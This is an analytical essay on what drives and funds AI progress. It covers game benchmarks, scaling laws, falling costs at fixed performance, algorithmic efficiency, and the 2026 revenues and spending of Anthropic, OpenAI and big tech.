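The training methods developed on games transferred to other tasks better than the game-playing skills did. In 2017 OpenAI researchers introduced a method for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it receives, and tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI used the method to train a system to play Dota 2 and later to train language models to follow instructions. Games were therefore useful for developing some of the methods behind modern AI, although language models got most of their knowledge from text.

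Togelius suggests that reinforcement learning works so well for programming because programming is itself a game with clear rewards, in which a program either passes its tests or fails. AI companies can therefore build training environments from work they want done, and no longer need the games industry to supply them.

### Games as a yardstick

A single game is a poor measure of progress in AI, because programmers can win by exploiting its peculiarities. Togelius and Yannakakis report in *General General Game AI* that programs entered in game-playing contests improved each year, even though the AI in them sometimes got simpler. Early entries in a car-racing contest relied heavily on machine learning, but programs made up largely of hand-written driving rules later beat them. In several rounds of a StarCraft contest, the winner consisted almost entirely of hand-written strategies.

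The General Video Game AI Competition, by contrast, created ten new games for each round, so nobody could tune a program to them in advance. General methods of search and learning did far better there than clever tricks. Togelius and Yannakakis want to test whether one system can also design levels, imitate different players and predict what people will enjoy, for any game.

The same problem arose with language models. In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with help from software that gave it maps and information about the screen. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence, thinks such results don't show that a system is generally intelligent. The internet is full of guides to Pokémon, so a model may already know a lot about the game. In *Measuring AGI*, Kamradt argues for comparing how efficiently systems and humans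 learn unfamiliar skills.

The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test uses small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The player has to explore and work out the rules and how to win. Humans can solve all of the games. By the foundation's figures, the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard supporting software. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game.

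This makes Togelius's view of the field look too pessimistic, at least for puzzle games. He told Seufert earlier in 2026 that researchers had "barely made any progress" on general game playing. His main example was an action game, Super Mario Bros., and he said no AI agent could reliably win unseen levels of it without a simulator to try out its moves. Both claims can be true, because ARC-AGI-3 lets a model think between moves, while Super Mario Bros. requires it to react in real time.

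A benchmark can speed up progress by giving developers a clear target and helping them see which methods work. But it is cheap to build and soon stops being useful, as the rise in scores from 0.5% to at least 63% in six months shows. The companies that pursued the target funded their models from other sources.

### Worlds that AI generates

AI models can now generate playable worlds, which could help with training and testing. Google's Project Genie turns a written description into a world that responds to the player's controls. When it came out in early 2026, shares in several game companies fell sharply. Togelius thinks investors overreacted. Sessions last only a minute, and even within that minute cars begin to look wrong and the physics becomes strange. Designers also find it hard to change one detail, because they can edit the world only by writing another description.

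Generated worlds could end the shortage of games for training AI agents. Researchers never had enough because people had to build every game by hand, and generating games automatically was already a goal of the General Video Game AI Competition. Google DeepMind has tested its game-playing agent, SIMA 2, in worlds made by Genie. However, an agent that practises in a generated world may also learn that world's errors, so the physics needs to improve before such worlds can replace a good simulator.

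Generated worlds could also help create the market that Laird and van Lent expected. Togelius imagines an open-world game in which a player can walk for four hours in any direction and find a city that nobody has seen before, with its own people and quests. A studio couldn't afford to build such places by hand for every player. But he also says that players expect a human to have designed what they paid for, so they may not value a generated city.

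### How much AI spending entertainment explains

Game studios are now cautious buyers of AI. Togelius told Seufert that it has become harder to recruit speakers for his annual summer school on game AI because companies worry about what their players will think. When Epic Games put an AI-voiced Darth Vader into Fortnite in May 2025, players got the character to swear almost immediately, and Epic had to fix it within hours. Language models now allow a game character such as a shopkeeper to hold a real conversation, but they can still make embarrassing mistakes.

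Companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend, partner or fictional character, come closest to the characters that Laird and van Lent wanted. They are popular but bring in little money. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2025 and reported annualized revenue of roughly $30 million, or $1.50 per user. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 220 million downloads of companion apps by July 2025 and expected the apps to earn about $120 million in app stores that year.

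People also use general chatbots for company or games, but this seems to be a small share of overall use. Researchers who analyzed ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI in 2025 classed 0.4% of messages as games and role-play, and another 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection.

Generated video earns somewhat more. Kling, a video generator owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, reached revenue of about $240 million a year in December 2025. Much of this came from professionals who make advertisements and other videos, so not all of it was spending on entertainment.

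Together, the companion apps and Kling bring in about $360 million a year. Even if these businesses had spent all of it on Nvidia's data-center products, that would have been less than 0.2% of Nvidia's $193.7 billion in data-center sales in the year to January 2026. The $360 million excludes other video generators and payments made outside app stores, but even ten times that amount would be under 2% of those sales.

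The share is much larger if entertainment includes social media. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok use AI to choose the content and advertisements each person sees. Meta earned about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all of it from advertising, and invested about $72 billion, much of it in data centers. It doesn't publish how it divides that investment between its feeds and its chatbots and new AI models. Entertainment therefore helps pay for AI on a large scale, but mostly through advertisers who want people's attention rather than players who want cleverer characters.

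## Whether AI has an exploitable property

Funding produces steady progress only if developers can use it to make the same kind of improvement repeatedly. Chipmakers could keep shrinking the transistor. AI developers can train a model with more computing power, find more efficient algorithms, run more copies of a trained model, or let a model compute for longer before it answers. All four have brought large gains, but the cost of further gains varies widely among them.

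### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its prediction error, which researchers call loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An error of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and an error of 2 corresponds to 14%.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this error to the resources used in training. For computing power C, it has the form

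L = E + A × C^(−α).

E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times the computing power. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.05, which gives

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the reducible error by 11%, and each doubling cuts it by 3.4%. This is the same kind of curve as Wright's law, with computing power in place of cumulative production, but it is much flatter than the curves with an exponent of 0.32 that are common in manufacturing.

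The exponent depends heavily on E. OpenAI's formula left E out, so it treated the whole error as reducible. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula in which E is 1.69. Their other figures imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the error above E, if developers divide computing power well between a larger model and more text. Halving the reducible error would then take only about 90 times the computing power. Both formulas describe much the same kind of model, so the choice between them mainly affects how poor the returns look.

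With either exponent, scaling up training counts as an exploitable property, and the pattern has held over many orders of magnitude.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these laws show very poor returns. If accuracy is one divided by error, OpenAI's exponents mean that the computing power required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of training data with about the 11th, and the size of the model with about the 13th. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem tractable when the resources it needs grow that steeply. The published graphs look more encouraging because both axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner.

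Yet AI's abilities have improved quickly. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under OpenAI's formula, a 70-fold increase lowers the error by only 19%. But GPT-2's writing often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 could pass many professional exams.

One reply is that small falls in error can bring large gains in ability. The error is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. If a model writes a page of correct grammar around a wrong answer, the few tokens that make the answer wrong hardly affect the average, so correcting them would lower it only slightly.

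Long tasks also magnify small improvements. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps completes a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. If it makes half as many mistakes, it succeeds 8% of the time, or about twelve times as often. But halving the mistakes only doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time. For models to have become able to complete much longer tasks, their mistakes on the important steps must have fallen far more than their average error did.

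*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work which found that test scores follow an S-curve as computing power is multiplied. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. A model that starts at 10% correct would then rise to 50%, 90% and 99% with successive increases. A tenfold increase adds 40 percentage points in the middle of the curve but only 9 near the top, even if the prediction error falls smoothly throughout.

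Ord's explanation is mainly economic. Spending on AI initially had so much room to grow that AI could improve a great deal even with very poor returns, and the value of a better model may rise much faster than its accuracy. If a 19% fall in error turns a curiosity into a product that millions of people pay for, the investment can still be worthwhile. This explains why companies kept scaling, but it also means progress depends on buyers who will pay for ever larger increases in spending.

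### Why a larger training run is not like a smaller transistor

Each round of shrinking roughly halved the cost of a transistor, even though new factories cost more. Larger training runs bring no such saving, because ten times the computing power on the same chips costs ten times as much.

Better chips offset part of this. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that collects data on AI, finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the computing power a fixed budget can buy grows tenfold in nearly six years. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does about 200 times as much work.

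Developers have taken less than six years to achieve each tenfold increase in computing power. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months, or increased 16-fold every two years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of eight came from spending, which nearly tripled each year.

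Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites a similar estimate from Epoch, that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continued for five years, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to more than $50 billion. At this rate, training costs double in less than seven months, compared with four years for chip factory costs under Rock's law.

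### Cheaper at a fixed level, dearer at the frontier

The closest equivalent to the cost of a transistor is the cost of a fixed level of AI performance. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this cost was falling 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman looked for the cheapest model that had reached each score by each date on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counted all the tokens it used.

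In one example, an OpenAI model from early 2025 scored 81% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science, at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

According to the same study, the cost of computing fell 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001, and the cost of DNA sequencing 1.8-fold a year between 2001 and 2025. But Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch tracked AI costs directly only from 2023. Three years of rapid decline don't show that AI costs can keep falling as fast for sixty years, and developers may have trained some models specifically to do well on these tests.

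At the frontier, however, costs have risen. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, though this estimate rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The two trends are compatible. If a given amount of computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much.

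Estimates of how fast prices fall at a fixed level of performance also vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI measured the price per token of models that reached certain scores and found declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used the list prices of hundreds of models and found a decline of only about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Annual fall in price, as a factor |
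| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a fixed score | About three years to 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Lowest cost per answer at a fixed score | From 2023 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

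Part of the difference comes from the number of tokens used. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps, so a model can cost less per token but more per answer. Gundlach and colleagues counted these extra tokens, as Epoch did in 2026. They also used data starting in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually steep early drop in prices, and included nearly ten times as many models per benchmark as the 2025 study.

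The MIT results and Epoch's newer figure may be compatible. Gundlach and colleagues found a 5.3-fold annual fall on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and an 11.7-fold annual fall on a mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). Their programming data are so sparse that they are consistent with no fall.

Zhu measured something else, with a regression of the form

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect.

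The month effects measure how prices change at constant capability. During the period, average list prices rose slightly, while the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations. Sellers typically charged about 75% more for one extra standard deviation. At that modest premium, the gain in capability alone would have lowered the quality-adjusted price by 0.58 a year in logarithms, but the 0.07 rise in list prices reduced the fall to 0.51, or 40% a year.

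Zhu's index covers expensive models as well as cheap ones, so it greatly understates the savings of a buyer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model. But this explains only part of the difference between Zhu's results and Epoch's. When Zhu followed only the cheapest models above two fixed levels of capability, prices fell by 37% and 57% a year, still much more slowly than in Epoch's study.

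The age of the capability probably matters too. Epoch found that costs fall 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Prices per token also exclude any savings from shorter answers. Zhu could not test Epoch's result directly, because the data on cost per task covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

The 40% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the total decline came in two months of 2025, when developers released cheap new models, and the index did not clearly move from January to July 2026. Zhu also found signs that some models had been trained on six of the benchmarks. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but reduced the estimated decline to 29% a year.

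Cost at a fixed score is the more relevant measure for judging whether AI has an exploitable property, because it comes closest to what developers must spend to repeat an earlier achievement. It still overstates technical progress, since the first company to reach a new level may charge a premium that disappears once competitors catch up.

### How fast algorithms improve

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate better algorithms from cheaper chips and thinner profits. They looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that host such models compete on price, so their prices should stay close to cost. Among the open-weight models that offered the best value, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 4.6-fold a year. Chips became about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43, which leaves

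4.6 / 1.43 = 3.2.

The mathematics test gives nearly the same result, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3-fold a year. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA Diamond. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. If the sample includes every open-weight model, it falls to 1.9 for mathematics and to slightly below one for GPQA Diamond, which would mean no progress. They suggest that developers of the other models were aiming for something else, such as speed.

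They compare their result with an experimental study by Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold improvement in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 after allowing for better hardware. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which supports a lower estimate than theirs.

Other estimates concern training. Korinek cites an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given error falls about 2.5-fold a year. Ho's team added a time trend to a scaling law and fitted it to models published between 2012 and 2023. A simpler method is to measure how much computing power developers need to reproduce one old result. OpenAI researchers did this for AlexNet in 2020 and found that matching its accuracy took 44 times less computing power than in 2012, or about 1.7-fold less each year.

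Most of these estimates therefore fall between 1.7-fold and 3-fold a year, but they don't all measure the same thing. A developer can reduce the computation needed for each answer by training a small model for longer, or by training it on a larger model's answers (distillation), but both methods add to the computation needed for training. Some of the 3-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found may therefore have come from shifting computation to training rather than reducing the total.

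Ord adds that better algorithms mostly lower A in the scaling law and leave α, which sets its steepness, unchanged. A 3-fold gain in efficiency then has the same effect as tripling the computing power, which reduces error by about 5% with OpenAI's exponent. The gain in accuracy is small, but a developer gets it without paying for three times as many chips.

### Train once, deploy many

Each person has to learn a skill separately, but a company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the computing power more than doubles the output.

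Let T be the computation spent on training a model and I the computation spent on running it. The argument starts from two assumptions about output, f:

1. Twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g.
2. Developers can trade training for running. If they use x times less training, they can keep output the same by using x^c times as much computation to run the model, so f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c).

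Setting x equal to T in the second equation gives f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Output is therefore proportional to

I × T^c.

Epoch's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If a company doubles its chips and uses them to double both training and running its models, output rises by a factor of 2^(1+c), which is 4 if c is 1 and about 2.8 if c is 0.5.

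Epoch's result is consistent with Ord's account of scaling, although it sounds much better. Epoch measures the benefit of training by how much computation it saves when the model is answering, while Ord measures it by the fall in error. Extra computation at answering time also has poor returns, so even a slightly better model can save a lot of it. A tenfold larger training run could reduce the error by 11% and also cut the computation needed to produce work of the old quality by a factor of ten.

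Companies can train a model once and then copy it, just as they design a chip or write a program once and then make millions of copies. AI adds a trade between training and running, which lets developers choose how much of the computation to do in advance.

Copying a model stops helping when there is no separate work for each copy. A thousand copies can answer a thousand customers at once, but they can't do a thousand steps at once if each step depends on the one before. They can all attempt the same hard problem, which helps if some attempts succeed and someone can recognize the right answer. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. More attempts don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

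Epoch says the trade between training and running usually works over only a few orders of magnitude. The argument still holds if developers keep the ratio of T to I within a suitable range, but each task requires some minimum amount of computation, and eventually more training no longer makes a model better at it. Epoch also leaves out price effects. If twice as many copies halve the price of their work, the company earns no more than before.

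### Computing for longer before answering

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering. The company's chart shows that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about the same number of percentage points to the model's accuracy on competition mathematics, until the score approaches 100%.

Developers can repeat this step, but longer reasoning raises the cost of every question, whereas the cost of a training run is spread across users. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its later o3 model at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

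Paying more per answer explains more of AI's recent progress on some tasks than on others. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that holding cost constant removes roughly half of the improvement over time. In mathematics and programming, record scores rose only 12 to 14% faster than scores adjusted for cost.

Ord estimates that, over seven years, models grew 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If computation rose in proportion to both, each task used 400 million times as much. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that bills have risen because models now complete much longer tasks. It estimates that, on the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a human, and that this share hasn't increased. This is good evidence that the work is affordable, but affordability doesn't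 make each further step cheaper.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, letting it do so is often more efficient than training it with more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved before. There is little public data on the returns to reinforcement learning, and its efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3.

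### What can be repeated, and what would exhaust it

Larger training runs come closest to the chipmakers' method, because developers can repeat the same step and predict the result. But a larger run doesn't make the next one more affordable, which was the most valuable feature of the chipmakers' method. In AI, the savings come from better algorithms and chips, so progress at the frontier depends on several sources of improvement and on growing budgets.

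Money is the most obvious limit on larger runs, but text could run out too. DeepMind's 2022 results suggest that model size and training data should grow in proportion, so four times the computing power requires twice the data. If computing power quadrupled every year for ten years, developers would need about 1,000 times as much data, and the amount people write doesn't grow that fast. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but this is harder in subjects without a reliable check.

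Better algorithms, like other advances in software, come from separate discoveries rather than one repeatable step, and nobody knows how many remain. Ord points out that people learn to reason without reading an internet's worth of text, so much more efficient methods than today's should exist. This makes an early physical limit unlikely, but researchers can't infer from it how to find the next improvement or how long that will take.

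Running more copies of a model is the easiest step to repeat, and it works as long as there are chips to run them and separate tasks for them to do. More copies can do more work, but they mostly cannot do harder tasks than one copy can.

Reasoning can keep getting longer until the extra accuracy is worth less than it costs. Growth in the reinforcement learning behind it may slow sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forecast based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. When reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a budget, a developer can increase it tenfold and spend only 9% more overall. When it accounts for half, the same increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large.

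## Who pays for AI, and whether the demand can last

Larger training runs and longer reasoning both need budgets that keep growing, and the money comes from users and investors. Users pay for what AI can do now, while investors pay in the hope that users will pay much more later. Sustained demand means that people are buying the improvements, and only users' payments show this. Investors can finance progress without such demand for some years, but not indefinitely.

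### What users and investors paid in 2026

The two largest companies whose main business is AI models are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. OpenAI is still private, and most of the figures available for it come from journalists.

| $ billion | Anthropic, from its filing | OpenAI | Basis of the OpenAI figure |
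| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 10 | Press reports on an investor presentation |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | about 50% | Same |
| Operating loss, including stock-based pay | 0.6 | 13.5 | *Financial Times* report |
| Cash flow | +3.9 in the first half of 2026 | −45 expected for all of 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Funds at the end of September | 132 | more than 130 | Company statement |
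| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | 895 | about 750 | *Wall Street Journal* report |

Most of the Anthropic figures appear in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

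On these figures, Anthropic's customers paid about 97% of its operating expenses in the third quarter. OpenAI's customers paid about 43%, and investors covered the rest. The comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). But this can't explain much of the difference in losses. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

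OpenAI depends much more on future growth. It expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Unnamed sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. To reach $105 billion in 2027 from that starting point, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by more than 10% every month.

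Some investors also sell to the AI companies they fund. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale. Epoch AI's *will financing bottleneck ai compute* describes another deal, in which lenders committed $34.5 billion for AI hardware that Anthropic will pay for over time, and Broadcom, a supplier, agreed to cover part of the debt if necessary. A chip sale financed this way shows that the supplier is confident, but it is weak evidence of demand from users.

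The largest investors are Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent more than $210 billion on data centers and other capital goods in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. That is nearly eight times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in the same quarter. One quarter's AI revenue doesn't have to cover all of that spending, because a data center lasts for years and also runs search engines, social media feeds and ordinary cloud services. The cloud companies have AI sales too, but adding them to the AI developers' revenue would count some money twice, since Anthropic and OpenAI spend much of what users pay them on cloud computing.

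Until recently, these four companies could pay for AI out of their profits from advertising, shopping and software. In the first nine months of 2026, they put $497 billion into capital spending, almost all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations generated, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Bank of America forecasts capital spending of up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, exceeding cash flow by about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Companies would have to borrow or sell shares to cover the difference.

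### What customers buy

Programming is the best-established market for AI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion between the first and third quarters of 2026. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) credits the surge early in the year to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. AI companies are still looking for a way into a much bigger market beyond coding, according to the article.

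Most of the money comes from businesses. About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 on Anthropic's products in the year to September, and Sacra, a research firm, calculates that they supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says most of the company's revenue also comes from business customers. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, only 8.5% of its weekly users.

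Office work is probably the second-largest market, though it is harder to measure because companies often buy AI as part of a larger software subscription. Microsoft's sales of cloud-based office software to businesses grew 17% in the third quarter, helped by its AI assistant, Copilot. OpenAI has released a cheaper model for jobs such as processing invoices, and a version of ChatGPT for investment banks.

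Advertising in ChatGPT recently reached $3 billion a year, according to OpenAI, or about 6% of the company's annualized revenue. For Google, AI may reduce income from searches. Its managers admit that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as traditional search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Google therefore has to improve its AI partly to keep its existing customers.

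Defence and science are small markets for these models so far. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $800 million would be 3% of what Anthropic and OpenAI earned in the third quarter of 2026. In science, Google's drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs received $82.5 million up front from two drug makers in 2024, with much larger payments to follow if the research succeeded.

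### Was Peake right about education?

Peake expected education to be a market about ten times as large as games. In the 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations, tutoring and teaching made up about 10% of messages, compared with about 4% for programming and 0.4% for games and role-play.

Spending looks very different. If businesses supply most of OpenAI's revenue, consumers paid it less than $5 billion in the third quarter. If 10% of that was for learning, consumers would spend less than $2 billion a year on it at that rate. This estimate is crude because students may be less likely to pay than other users, and because it leaves out specialized learning apps. Learning could still bring in several times as much as companion apps and the video generator Kling, which bring in about $360 million.

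So Peake may have been right that education would be a larger market for AI than entertainment. But $2 billion is less than 2% of the annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so education financed little of the technology. An employer will pay a lot to save an hour of a programmer's time, while a student can usually get homework help from the free version. Learners also mostly use general-purpose models that other customers pay for, which is nearly the reverse of Peake's plan for learning games to create the market for AI.

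### Is demand for AI elastic?

Demand is elastic if a lower price brings in more revenue. Prices have fallen and revenue has soared, so it is tempting to conclude that demand for AI is very elastic. If price were the only influence on demand, the elasticity would be

ε = 1 + ln(growth in revenue) / ln(fall in price),

with both changes expressed as factors. The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about 5.5-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If prices fell 1.7-fold, as in Zhu's index, the elasticity is 4.2. If they fell 13-fold, as Epoch AI estimates for a fixed level of performance, it is 1.7.

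Neither figure really measures elasticity, because the formula gives a value above one whenever revenue rises while prices fall, whatever made revenue rise. An elasticity of 0.8 would fit the same data if better models and new customers had raised demand six- to nine-fold independently of price.

Anthropic's accounts show how misleading the formula can be. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while heavier use raised it by far more. These figures imply that prices fell by about 3 to 5% and use rose by about half. If the price cuts had caused all of the extra use, the elasticity would be between 8 and 12, which is implausibly high, so most of the growth in use must have had other causes.

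Anthropic gave investors a more favorable example. After it cut prices for a model released in November 2025, its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%. But use of Claude Code was growing rapidly at the same time, so the price cut may not explain all of the increase. A better model can also create demand that a price cut could not, because a company won't pay for software that fails at the job it needs done.

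Existing customers appear to account for most of Anthropic's revenue growth. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the previous 12 months had risen about 13-fold. If the two figures cover comparable periods, existing customers account for roughly 70% of current revenue. They could have increased their spending because of lower prices, better models or growing familiarity with the tools, but the effect of each can't be determined from the accounts. Anthropic could measure the effect of price by cutting it for a random selection of customers while leaving the model unchanged.

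Some evidence suggests that customers pay for real improvements and hold back when a new model offers them little. The *Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6, which users liked, in September, and then stalled, largely because the successor, GPT-6.2, disappointed them. The explanation for the stall comes from unnamed sources, and two launches are a very small sample.

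### More use without much more output

A company can use far more AI without producing much more of what it sells. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 open-source software projects that adopted the AI programming tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 30% and the code became about 41% more complex. Both increases lasted, and the study found that they slowed later work. The projects adopted Cursor before the best programming agents of 2026 existed, so the effect may differ now.

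Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap later in the process. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

The gap between coding and releases is about what we would expect if AI speeds up only part of the job. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and planning, testing and review take the rest. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast would then increase releases by only 27%. Better AI could speed up the other steps too. The weak growth in downloads is more worrying for AI companies, because businesses buy programming tools to make software that people want. If users don't want more software, faster programming mainly helps companies cut costs.

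Surveys of companies also show use growing faster than results. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from 39% in the 2025 survey. These figures are managers' own assessments, and a company that has just begun using agents may not profit from them for some time.

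The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. (The Bureau broadened its question in late 2025, so comparisons with earlier figures exaggerate the growth.) The survey counts a small shop and a large bank equally, so it is a poor measure of spending. Still, the rise is far too slow to explain a 5.5-fold increase in revenue, which again suggests that most of the revenue growth came from heavier use by existing customers.

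### Shortages of electricity and chips

In the spring of 2026, AI companies couldn't meet demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes Anthropic's paying customers running into usage limits and outages. The head of a cloud company, quoted in Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026), said the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for." Memory chips were scarce too, and their prices had risen steeply as AI data centers bought more of them.

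These shortages limit supply, and they are compatible with very strong demand. A supply shortage raises prices and makes customers wait, whereas weak demand lowers prices and leaves sellers with unsold stock. Two pieces of evidence point to a supply shortage. Anthropic was still paying significantly more for computing power under short-term contracts than under long-term ones in the third quarter, and Microsoft cut its planned capital spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

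By December there were signs of change. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) appeared alongside a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. One headline can't show whether demand had weakened or new data centers had caught up with it.

Shortages also make elasticity harder to estimate. If Anthropic turned customers away in the spring, its sales understated demand, and some of its later growth came from new capacity rather than rising demand. A price cut during a shortage might bring in no extra sales.

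### Can users keep paying for improvement?

The best reason to expect lasting demand is that cheap cognitive work has so many possible uses. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, while Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of about $108 billion, less than 0.2% of that. AI can't do most of this work today, and much of it is physical. But each new ability could bring in another group of buyers, as cheaper and better chips did. Redwood Research estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as a human on the longest tasks it can complete, which suggests that many buyers would pay more than they do now.

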